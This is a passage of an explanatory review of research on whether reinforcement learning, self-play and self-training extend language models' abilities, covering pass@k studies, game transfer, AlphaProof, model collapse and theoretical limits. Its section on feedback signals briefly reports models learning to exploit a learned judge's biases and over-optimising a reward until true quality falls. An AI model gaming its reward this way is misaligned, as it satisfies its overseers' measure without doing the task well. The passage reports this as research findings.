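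Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it already gives sometimes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next word, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, when the model was allowed to vary its answers, it solved 60 per cent of these problems within four attempts and all 29 within 64.

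Some of the gain came from formatting rather than mathematics. In a second small model, Du and colleagues found that training had mainly strengthened internal features linked to layout, such as breaks between steps. When they artificially boosted these features in the untrained model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5 per cent). The share that was correct in any format changed much less. Longer training did improve the mathematics, raising the share correct in any format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent over 2,000 further steps.

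*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning on a single problem made a model considerably better at mathematics, and one problem can hardly have taught it much that it didn't already know.

### The invisible leash

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question, which shows losses that an average can hide. One was ProRL, a small model that its developers had trained for unusually long while taking steps to keep its answers varied. Other researchers have cited ProRL as evidence that prolonged training extends what a model can do. Wu and colleagues gave the later version of ProRL and its base model the same 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each.

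| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only ProRL | 48 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Prolonged training added some solutions but lost more than three times as many. Chance affects which rare solutions turn up in a particular run, but chance alone would make gains and losses about equal.

The losses came with large gains in reliability. On a set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96 per cent at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the base model, and both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent.

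Such losses are a problem for a system meant to keep improving, because the next round of training would learn from rare correct answers. Wu and colleagues followed another small model through 300 steps of reinforcement learning. On a set of olympiad problems, the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 88.0 to 79.7 per cent. On two harder tests, it improved a little during training but lost that gain before the end.

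### The same test on self-play

These experiments used problems from existing collections. In self-play the model also writes the problems, which might lead it to solutions it would not otherwise reach. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this by training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using Absolute Zero and evaluating them on programming and competition mathematics.

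The self-play models did better than the base models with few attempts and worse with many. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that self-play lost solutions and no sign that it added any. Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play may preserve more of the base model's range than ordinary reinforcement learning because the problems in self-play keep changing. The proposer wrote harder problems as training went on, but the variety of the model's output still fell. It fell more slowly in a 3-billion-parameter version whose proposer received no training.

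Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit, based on the leash argument. Training adjusts the probabilities of the answers a model might give, but it can't reward an answer with zero probability because the model never produces it. They conclude that self-play can't reach solutions outside the base model's range.

Taken literally, this proves very little. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible string some probability above zero, so it could in principle produce any solution. By the same standard, AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new, because its untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, and so to every brilliant game.

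The practical version of the argument is stronger. If a solution turns up once in a thousand attempts and the model makes eight attempts at each problem, all eight will fail more than 99 per cent of the time, leaving the model no success to learn from. If the solution turns up once in a billion attempts, the model will almost never find it in training.

### Self-play with a fixed target

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which appeared in 2024, is a different kind of self-play with a limit built into its goal. It starts from a collection of questions with good reference answers, often written by people. In each round, the current model answers the same questions. A new version then learns to make the reference answers more likely and the current model's answers less likely, and it becomes the current model for the next round. As in board game self-play, the opponent is an earlier version of the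 model, but the new version can win only by writing more like the reference answers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's behaviour. If each round finds the best possible solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability)^(1 − α) × (reference probability)^α

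where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the reference gives the first one 90 per cent of the time, and the model starts at 50 per cent. With α = ½, the model moves to 75 per cent after one round, then 84, then 87. It gets ever closer to 90 per cent and never passes it. More generally, a standard measure of the distance between the model and the reference shrinks by at least the fraction α in every round.

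This result limits only how the model writes, but test scores levelled off as well. Li and colleagues ran their own variant of SPIN on a model with 4 billion parameters. Its average score on four tests of knowledge and common sense rose by 2.4 points in the first round, 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third. They continued to six rounds and saw little further improvement.

SPIN can also become unstable. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACE* that SPIN's scores peaked in the second round and then declined. They explain that SPIN rewards a gap between the reference answers and the model's own. When the two become alike, the gap disappears and every possible change to the model scores equally well, so training no longer has a direction. In Li and colleagues' tests, SPIN mostly kept improving slightly through the third round, so the decline doesn't happen with every model.

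The limit doesn't apply to Absolute Zero or to self-play with a proof checker. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one that no person has written.

### How rare solutions can become common

Sharpening the skills a model already has can let it solve problems that it would never have solved in practice, because long solutions consist of steps. The sharpening argument leaves this out by treating each solution as a unit that the model either can or can't produce. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right one time in ten. If the steps are independent, the whole proof appears once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems makes the model right nine times in ten at each step, the proof appears about once in three attempts.

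This requires a supply of problems that lead up to the hard one, which self-play can provide. The simpler theorems in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues may have helped in this way with problems that plain reinforcement learning never solved.

Help from another model can do the same. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave a model 256 attempts at each problem in a large set to find the limit of its ability. They then picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that were just out of reach. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these 20 problems, and the learner trained on them before ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts averaged 9.8 percentage points above the base model's across five models and three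 mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained one base model in two ways on the same mathematics problems. Training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 41 per cent with one attempt, compared with 36 per cent for the model trained on worked solutions, but with 256 attempts it scored 55 per cent, compared with 67.

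Both results suggest that a little outside information widens a model's range more than further practice on its own answers does. They do not show that the information has to come from outside, because neither experiment included a proposer.

### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest cases of new solutions come from formal mathematics, where a system can search very widely because a computer can check each proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search related to AlphaZero's and uses Lean to check the proofs. AlphaProof trained on tens of millions of formal problems that another model had translated from human-written mathematics.

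For the hardest problems, AlphaProof added a stage that resembles proposer–solver self-play. A language model wrote a very large number of variations on the target problem, and AlphaProof trained on them while still attempting the target. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved completely. The proofs took days of computation.

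AlphaProof solved problems well beyond what a language model could solve in a few hundred attempts, by practising on variations made for each target problem. The competition result doesn't show how much practice, search and computing power each contributed. Each set of variations also helped with only one target, so this practice is better evidence that self-play can find a hard-to-reach solution than that it makes a model more capable in general.

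Results from October 2026 go further because they concern questions that mathematicians had not settled. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt per problem. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

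These manuscripts rule out the simplest form of the sharpening argument, in which a model can only repeat solutions it has read. They provide much less evidence about self-play, because outsiders know little about how OpenAI trained the model, including whether it practised on problems it had made up. Outsiders also could not give its base model thousands of attempts at the same questions, which is the test Yue and colleagues would apply.

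### From simple games to mathematics

The evidence so far concerns problems much like those in training. For a general agent, it matters just as much whether practice at one task improves performance on others. Such transfer is at least possible in a language model, because it uses the same network for every task.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on three simple text games, then tested them on mathematics and science. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker), and a negotiation over resources. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and got a reward only for the final result.

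One side often has an advantage in these games, so a win by the favoured side is weak evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore subtracts the recent average for that game and side from each result. Without this correction, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

Training lasted 400 steps and included no mathematics problems. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives averages over eight tests, six of them in mathematics.

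| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Other controls changed the opponent. Training against random moves made the model worse. Against a fixed opponent, a Google Gemini model, the learner's win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning scores improved less than under self-play and then levelled off. So it seems to matter that the opponent improves along with the learner.

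Liu and colleagues think games teach habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the self-play model reasoned case by case in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of the solutions, where they are less often useful.

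Better use of existing skills explains these results more easily than new skills do. A model trained on a lot of mathematics has already seen many arguments by cases, and poker can reward it for using them. Kuhn poker has only three cards, yet training on it alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games did. The three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while the last model in the table, which had already been trained to reason at length, gained only 1.4. If the games taught mathematical skills that the models lacked, that model should have gained more. Testing the models with many attempts per problem would check this more directly.

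### Attempts to repeat the result

One later attempt did not reproduce the gain on every test. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on the same 4-billion-parameter model. On the competition test AMC-23, its SPIRAL model scored 45 per cent and the untrained model 50, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. The test has only 40 questions, so the drop is two questions and could easily be chance, but the absence of a large gain is harder to explain that way.

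Feng and colleagues suspect that SPIRAL also rewards habits that only help in the game, such as remembering which card beats which. In their own version, GPT-4 judges the reasoning behind the moves. A win counts for more if the reasoning was general enough to apply elsewhere, and reasoning that develops over the game earns a bonus. This version scored 60 per cent on AMC-23. Its gains therefore come partly from a stronger model's judgement and not only from self-play.

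A larger project, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), supports transfer from games but attributes only a small share of it to self-play. The researchers had language models write 26 new two-player games. A second model programmed each game separately from the same written rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two programs ever produced different results. Adding SPIRAL's three games and varying the rules, board sizes and notation produced 336 variants.

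A 4-billion-parameter model first learned from games that a 32-billion-parameter teacher had played against itself, and then trained through its own self-play. The scores are averages over 13 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Teacher's play on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Teacher's answers to problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Teacher's play on the full set of games | 62.5 |
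| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

The teacher accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play for 2.4. Most of the teacher's contribution, 15.3 points, came from its answers to problems other than games. The benefit grew with the number of different games, but moving from three games to the full set added only 1.9 points when the amount of training text was the same. This growth is the best sign in these experiments that new games can teach something beyond the better use of old skills.

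## Can a closed system improve without limit in theory?

Experiments show where particular systems stalled, but a better design might always go further. Some researchers have therefore turned to theory, either to set out conditions under which a system could keep improving alone or to try to prove that it can't.

### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it has started. An agent learns inside the system, and an outside observer judges how good the agent is but never gives it feedback. A closed system need not be a closed domain. Schaul's example is a circle of philosophers who debate undisturbed for thousands of years, and no computer could determine who won such a debate.

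He argues that the agent can master any ability the observer cares about if three conditions hold:

- **Feedback** must be informative and must agree with the observer's verdict. The agent never sees that verdict, so it learns from a stand-in such as a reward. If the two come apart, further training takes the agent away from what the observer wanted. Learning can correct the agent's behaviour, but it can't correct the feedback.
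- **Coverage** must be broad enough. The agent's own behaviour determines which situations it learns from, and accurate feedback doesn't help with situations that never come up.
- **Capacity** must be sufficient, in both memory and computing power.

A board game meets the first condition because the observer wants to know who wins, and the rules determine exactly that, however strong the players become. The game doesn't guarantee the other two. KataGo misjudged rings of stones at least partly because self-play rarely produced them, so coverage failed even though the feedback was perfect. AlphaGo Zero's flat final curve may reflect a lack of capacity, if its network was as undersized as Neumann and Gros suspect.

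In ordinary language, the first condition is the hard one to meet. Schaul points out that next-word prediction provides a reliable signal but is a poor match for what people want from a model. Human preferences match better but come from outside the system, and an agent can learn to exploit a learned judge that imitates them. He proposes many narrow "language games", each with its own reliable score, and a critic that decides which games are worth playing. That critic can also make mistakes, but its job is easier because it can wait to see what the agent learned from a game before judging it.

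Schaul's most concrete example is a closed system for mathematics, with the proof checker Lean, a collection of unproved statements and a reward for each new proof. The agent can also write lemmas, smaller results that help to prove larger ones. Schaul imagines it building up lemmas until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean experiments by Bailey and colleagues resemble this design, and they show why the second condition matters. Lean kept checking proofs correctly while the unguided proposer drifted into writing useless "or" statements.

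Schaul's paper argues for its conclusion without proving it, and its conditions come close to assuming that conclusion. For example, coverage is "broad enough" only if it includes whatever the agent needs to learn. The conditions are more useful as a checklist for finding out why a system stalled. Schaul also sets aside the third condition because computing power may keep growing, but this ignores how much compute each gain requires. In Hex, every 400 Elo points took about six times as much compute as the previous 400, so a system with no ceiling in principle could still reach a point where further improvement takes too much compute to be practical.

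### What "open-ended" means

Mastering one ability, however hard, eventually comes to an end, but an open-ended process does not. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended, for a particular observer, if the things it produces stay both novel and learnable.

To make this exact, they let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's average error in predicting the system's *T*th product after studying the first *t*.

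- The system is novel if, for any fixed *t* and any later *T*, a still later product *T*′ is harder to predict: ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- It is learnable if studying more of the history always helps: ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

A television showing static fails the first test because the observer soon learns that the picture is random, and after that it gets no harder to predict. A television that keeps jumping to an arbitrary new channel fails the second because past channels don't help predict the next one. A series of new aircraft designs could pass both tests for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from them, and a sufficiently advanced alien might find nothing new in them.

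By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human observers. Its successive versions played winning moves that experts didn't expect, and players who studied them improved. Hughes and colleagues add that it was narrow, since more Go can't by itself lead to new science. It also couldn't have stayed open-ended forever, because perfect play exists and a program that reached it would produce nothing new. DeepMind's AdA was broader, with 25 billion task variants to draw on, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network.

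A system can meet the definition without improving, because the definition concerns what the system produces. Hughes and colleagues observe that Wikipedia, read in a sensible order, would seem open-ended until the reader's memory filled up, but the encyclopedia doesn't improve by being read.

### Zenil's theorem on self-training

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that a model which learns from its own output must eventually degenerate. Let *P* be the distribution of real data, such as all human writing, and *Qₜ* the distribution of what the model produces after *t* rounds. The next model trains on a mixture:

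*P*′ₜ = αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)*Qₜ*

Here αₜ is the share of fresh data from outside. The next model is the one that fits this mixture most closely.

If the share of outside data, α, stays fixed above zero and the model can fit any mixture perfectly, *Qₜ* approaches *P*. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − α. With 1 per cent outside data, 99 per cent of the gap would close in about 460 rounds. The two main results cover what happens without a lasting share of outside data.

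In the first case, αₜ is zero and the model loses variety. Each round draws a finite sample of *N* outputs, which misses many of the rare ones. A new model that fits the sample closely gives the missing outputs no probability, and with no outside data they can't return. Suppose the model produces a certain phrase once in a thousand outputs. A sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of missing the phrase, in which case it disappears for good. Over many rounds the model narrows to a few kinds of output.

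In the second, αₜ shrinks towards zero and the model drifts. Zenil follows the average, μₜ, of some measurable feature of the output:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ_P + ξₜ

where μ_P is the average in real data and ξₜ is a random training error. The term αₜμ_P pulls the model back towards reality. As αₜ shrinks the pull fades, and the errors add up like the steps of someone wandering at random. Zenil extends the argument to groups of models that train on one another's output. A group holds on to its variety for longer but still forgets whatever its members jointly neglect.

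### Which systems meet the assumptions?

The first result doesn't give a useful estimate of how quickly models degrade. If each new model copied its sample exactly, the chance that two random outputs differ would fall by a fraction 1/*N* per round on average, where *N* is the sample size. With a million samples, halving it would take about 700,000 rounds. Real models also make fitting errors, which could do damage much sooner, but the theorem can't be used to estimate how much sooner. The second result depends on the random errors staying the same size. If each round used a larger sample than the last, the errors could shrink fast enough for the total drift to stay bounded.

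A larger difficulty is that the theorem describes a model that trains on everything it produces, whereas self-play usually selects which outputs to learn from. Zenil accepts this for games like those AlphaZero played, and exempts any system in which a "formal, executable environment" determines what is true. That exemption covers AlphaProof, the Lean experiments, and Absolute Zero, where running Python code gives the correct answers. R-Zero comes closest to the theorem's conditions because it has no outside check, but it still selects which of its answers to learn from. Its decline is therefore consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

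The theorem also measures success by closeness to real data. AlphaGo Zero played far better than a network trained to imitate human moves, but it predicted those moves less accurately, so its progress would look like drift if measured by distance from human games.

The theorem applies to a system that is "autonomous" in the sense of being cut off from the world, which is a much stronger condition than working without human help. Zenil takes the idea of an intelligence explosion to imply that the share of outside data shrinks toward zero, but a system could work without people and still take in data, for example by running a laboratory or operating a telescope.

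### Model collapse in experiments

Zenil formalized an effect that researchers had already observed. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse, and that the rarest parts of the original data disappear first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

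Whether models get worse when trained on their predecessors' output depends on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round. When the new stories were added to the original ones and all the earlier output, the error stayed level or fell. The quantity of data alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on an entirely machine-made set that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

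If every round adds an equal batch of data and keeps the earlier ones, the original data make up 1/*n* of the set after *n* batches. That share tends to zero, yet the error doesn't grow without limit, which counts against a broad reading of Zenil's theorem. The theorem itself isn't contradicted, because its mixture contains only fresh data and the latest model's output, with no archive. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error has a fixed upper limit in a simplified linear model. The error that round *i* adds shrinks as 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

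GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. A fixed set of examples from outside the loop protected the later models, regardless of who or what wrote those examples.

A model can avoid collapse, however, without improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. In one experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, on pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes collapse as persisting in larger models and as highly sensitive to even small amounts of synthetic data. This disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that grows without bound, while others use it for different kinds of decline.

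### Repeated pretraining on OLMo-2

Most of the early evidence came from very small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on OLMo-2, a family of capable open models, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round the model wrote a billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and then trained on that text alone. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning for the runs in which the model wrote without a prompt.

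| Training | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| One round on its own text | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| Two rounds | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| Three rounds | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| One round on the developers' second-stage training text instead | 60.6 | 65.3 |

Starting each piece of text with a few words from the original training data didn't prevent the decline. Filtering the output by how predictable it was to the model didn't help either. When GPT-4o compared samples of the generated text with the original data, it rated the smaller model's text better 11 per cent of the time in the first round and 1 per cent in the third.

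The losses are small, about 1 to 2 points after three rounds, but they appear at both model sizes and with every kind of prompt. The last row of the table partly rules out a fault in the training settings. It also shows that the larger model gained nothing on average from a billion tokens of the developers' text, so its failure to improve when trained on its own writing is weaker evidence than its decline.

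Nakamura and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the self-improvement others report probably came from "external intelligence" that people built into the process. Apart from a filter for predictability, the experiment had no step that separated good text from bad, so it tests what happens without Schaul's first condition. A program that checks answers, such as a Python interpreter, supplies that condition but isn't intelligent in the usual sense.

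Nobody has worked out the minimum rate of outside signal that would keep a self-training loop improving. Chen and colleagues list this first among the open problems in their survey.

### How computation can add knowledge

Zenil also relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If someone calculates *Z* from *Y* alone, *Z* can't contain more information about a source *X* than *Y* did. A model that learns only from its predecessor's output therefore can't have more information about the world than its predecessor had. Yet AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and an untrained network, and became better than any human player. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats this as a paradox and resolves it by accounting for how much computation a learner can do.

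The inequality doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. Anyone who knows that 8,051 is the product of two primes already has, in this sense, all the information about which primes they are, but finding 83 and 97 still takes some effort. The rules of chess determine perfect play in the same way, but finding it by searching every possible game would take more time than any real computer has. A program that plays millions of games therefore gains something it couldn't have got by reading the rules, and its network stores the result for use in later games. This kind of learnable information failed to rise in some language-model loops.

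Both sides are therefore right about different kinds of knowledge. Computation can derive the consequences of a system's data and rules, and mathematics, programming and board games consist largely of such consequences. A closed system might keep getting better at mathematics for as long as it had computing power, but it couldn't learn facts that its data and rules leave open, such as whether a new drug is safe for patients.

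Only part of AI research can be done by computation alone. A training run is itself a computation, so a system with enough hardware could test a new learning method without any new data. Checking whether the resulting model understands a changing world, or does what its users want, also requires facts about that world and those users.

### A limit on programs that rewrite themselves

*The Computational Boundary of Inference* (Lu, 2026) presents another negative result, which sounds more sweeping. It applies computability theory, which studies what programs can work out with unlimited time and memory. Let *A* be a fixed source of answers that a program may consult, and let *C*(*A*) be the set of yes-or-no problems that programs with access to *A* can decide. *C*(*A*) never includes *A*′, the halting problem of deciding which of those programs eventually stop.

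Lu considers a program that repeatedly rewrites itself. If *eₛ* is the program after *s* rewrites and *F* is the rule for rewriting, which must itself be computable with the help of *A*, then

*eₛ₊₁* = *F*(*eₛ*)

The problem the program decides still belongs to *C*(*A*) however many times it rewrites itself. This is because each new version is still a program with access to *A*, and *C*(*A*) contains every problem such programs can decide.

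Every AI system on an ordinary digital computer meets these assumptions, provided *A* includes all the data the system can access. The result therefore applies to real systems, but it rules out very little. Even when *A* is empty, *C*(*A*) contains every yes-or-no problem that any computer could solve, including whether a given chess position is a win. A program that plays chess at random could rewrite itself to play perfectly without leaving the set. Lu acknowledges that a system may improve dramatically in practice while staying inside *C*(*A*).

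In their survey, Chen and colleagues go further and take the result to mean that repeated internal revision can't produce the "qualitative capability jump" that accounts of recursive self-improvement assume. This follows only if the jump means solving problems that no program with the same resources could solve. Good's argument requires only that machines can design better machines, and nothing suggests that doing so requires a solution to the halting problem.

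Lu also shows that a process of endless revision can reach *A*′ if only its final answers count. For example, it can judge whether a program stops by answering "no", running the program, and changing the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The answer for every program is eventually right, but there is no general method for telling when a "no" is final, so the extra power is of little use to anyone who needs an answer by a certain date.

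### Growth in a graph of theorems

Mathematics is the natural place to look for a positive guarantee, because proof checkers provide reliable feedback and there are infinitely many theorems. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, picture all theorems as points in a network, or graph. A line joins two theorems only if every prover of the kind being trained has a similar chance of proving each. Their guarantee rests on five assumptions:

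1. Training starts from some theorems with known proofs.
2. A prover trained on enough examples from a set of proved theorems will succeed on nearly all of that set, with a chance of at least *p* on each attempt. It may fail on a small share, ε.
3. The chance of success changes by at most *p*/2 between neighbouring theorems.
4. The proposer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite and well connected. For any finite group of theorems, the lines that lead out of the group make up at least a share 1/κ of all the line-ends at its members.

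In each round of the loop, the prover trains on the theorems it has, and the proposer takes a random step from each theorem to a neighbour. By the third assumption, the prover has a chance of at least *p*/2 of proving a neighbour of any theorem it has mastered, so it should find a proof in a modest number of attempts. Lean or a similar program checks the proof, and the new theorems become the next training set.

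Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can handle after *t* rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2*t*)

The guaranteed number grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). If the graph is an endlessly branching tree in which every theorem has three neighbours, κ is 3 and ε must be below 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. With ε at 2 per cent, the guaranteed number rises by about 8 per cent a round and doubles every nine or ten rounds. At 6 per cent, the formula does not guarantee any growth.

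The guarantee also depends on the connection requirement. If theorems formed a single long chain, any stretch of it, even one of 1,000 theorems, would have only two links to theorems outside it. A random walk would spend most of its time on theorems it had already visited, and the guarantee would fail.

These assumptions correspond closely to Schaul's conditions. The proof checker provides the feedback, and the fourth and fifth assumptions provide the coverage. The second assumption includes capacity, because it lets one fixed kind of prover learn each new set of theorems from the same number of examples, however large the set is. This is plausible if a few general methods can prove all the new theorems. If the theorems keep requiring new ideas, a network of fixed size would eventually run out of capacity, as undersized networks seem to in board games.

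Exponential growth is also less like compounding improvement than it sounds. The proposer moves one step per round, so after 100 rounds the guarantee covers only theorems within 100 steps of the starting set. The number of these theorems grows exponentially because the graph branches. A stronger prover doesn't take longer steps or finish its rounds sooner. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the walk will ever reach a particular target, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

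Chen and Li warn that a prover could satisfy the guarantee with ever longer arithmetic problems, so they suggest a second measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of something the prover already knows. For example, if one prover knows six closely related theorems and another knows three in each of two distant areas, the second has more within reach. Their improved proposer favours neighbouring theorems that bring more of the graph within a few steps. Because it judges each theorem by the area around it, it could still miss a distant field connected to the rest only by a long, unpromising path.

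## What replaces winning and losing outside games?

The rules of Go determine who wins, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid. Most work that a general agent might do, such as writing a report or planning an experiment, has neither a winner nor a checker. This makes it hard to meet Schaul's first condition, that feedback must agree with what the observer wants, and whoever trains the agent has to find a substitute for these signals.

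### Four kinds of feedback

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the possible substitutes by how far a training loop can trust them, starting with the most reliable.

| Signal | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows | The theorem may be trivial, or may not say what its author meant |
| Running a program | A test suite runs code that a model wrote | Code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs |
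| Learned judge | A language model grades an essay | The writer can learn to exploit the judge's biases |
| The model's own confidence | A model gets a reward for answers it considers likely | A model can be confident and wrong |

The most reliable signals cover the fewest tasks. Formal checkers are reliable, but nobody can write one for a short story. A model's confidence estimate is available for any task, but it is a less reliable signal.

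Learned judges fall in between. In one 2023 study that Chen and colleagues cite, language models that compared answers agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, but they favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. In another, Leo Gao and colleagues trained models to score well with a learned judge. The true quality of the answers rose at first, then fell as the models optimised the score further.

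Chen and colleagues observe that systems with more reliable signals have improved themselves more, but they call this a pattern in the literature, "not a measured law". Formal checkers and test suites exist mainly in mathematics and programming, where experiments also take few resources, so the subject may explain part of the pattern. When Pu and colleagues kept the subject the same and filtered out bad problems, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers.

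### Revising without outside evidence

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, tested what happens when a model revises its answers without outside information. Three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, worked on tasks in arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection, then tried to improve each answer over ten rounds. In half of the 144 runs, they received no outside information. In the other half, they got one check at round 3, such as a single calculation, and then continued alone.

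DeVilling measured the edit distance between successive drafts, which is roughly the share of the text that would have to change to turn one into the next. Without outside information, it fell by 55 per cent, from an average of 0.193 in rounds 1 and 2 to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. The fall was 37 per cent for Gemini and 84 per cent for Claude. In the runs with a check, edit distance rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it.

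The accuracy results are better evidence that the models were stuck than the smaller edits are, because a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it. On the arithmetic and programming tasks, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were rewording their answers without correcting them. After the check, the models changed their answers more, but that doesn't show that the answers got better. Larger and newer models may be better at finding their own mistakes.

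Training a model on its own confidence can do more harm than asking it to revise. Chen and colleagues report that *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that such rewards favour confident mistakes. A model might be 90 per cent sure of a wrong answer to one question and 60 per cent sure of a right answer to another. If its reward equals its confidence, training strengthens the wrong answer more. R-Zero's majority answers carry a similar risk.

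### Problems from documents and web searches

One way to bring in outside evidence is to build problems from material the model didn't write. SPICE (2025), short for "self-play in corpus environments", creates new tasks from a collection of ordinary documents. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, object that the collection limits how much the model can learn, though that limit may be high if the collection is large enough.

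Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, use a search engine instead. One language model plays both proposer and solver.

1. The program picks an answer from a prepared list, such as a person's name.
2. The proposer searches for facts connected with that answer and writes a question that leads to it.
3. The solver gets the documents that the proposer found, mixed with some unrelated ones, and tries to answer without searching. If it fails, the program discards the question.
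4. The solver then tries the question several times using only the search engine. It earns a reward for each correct answer, and the proposer earns 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed.

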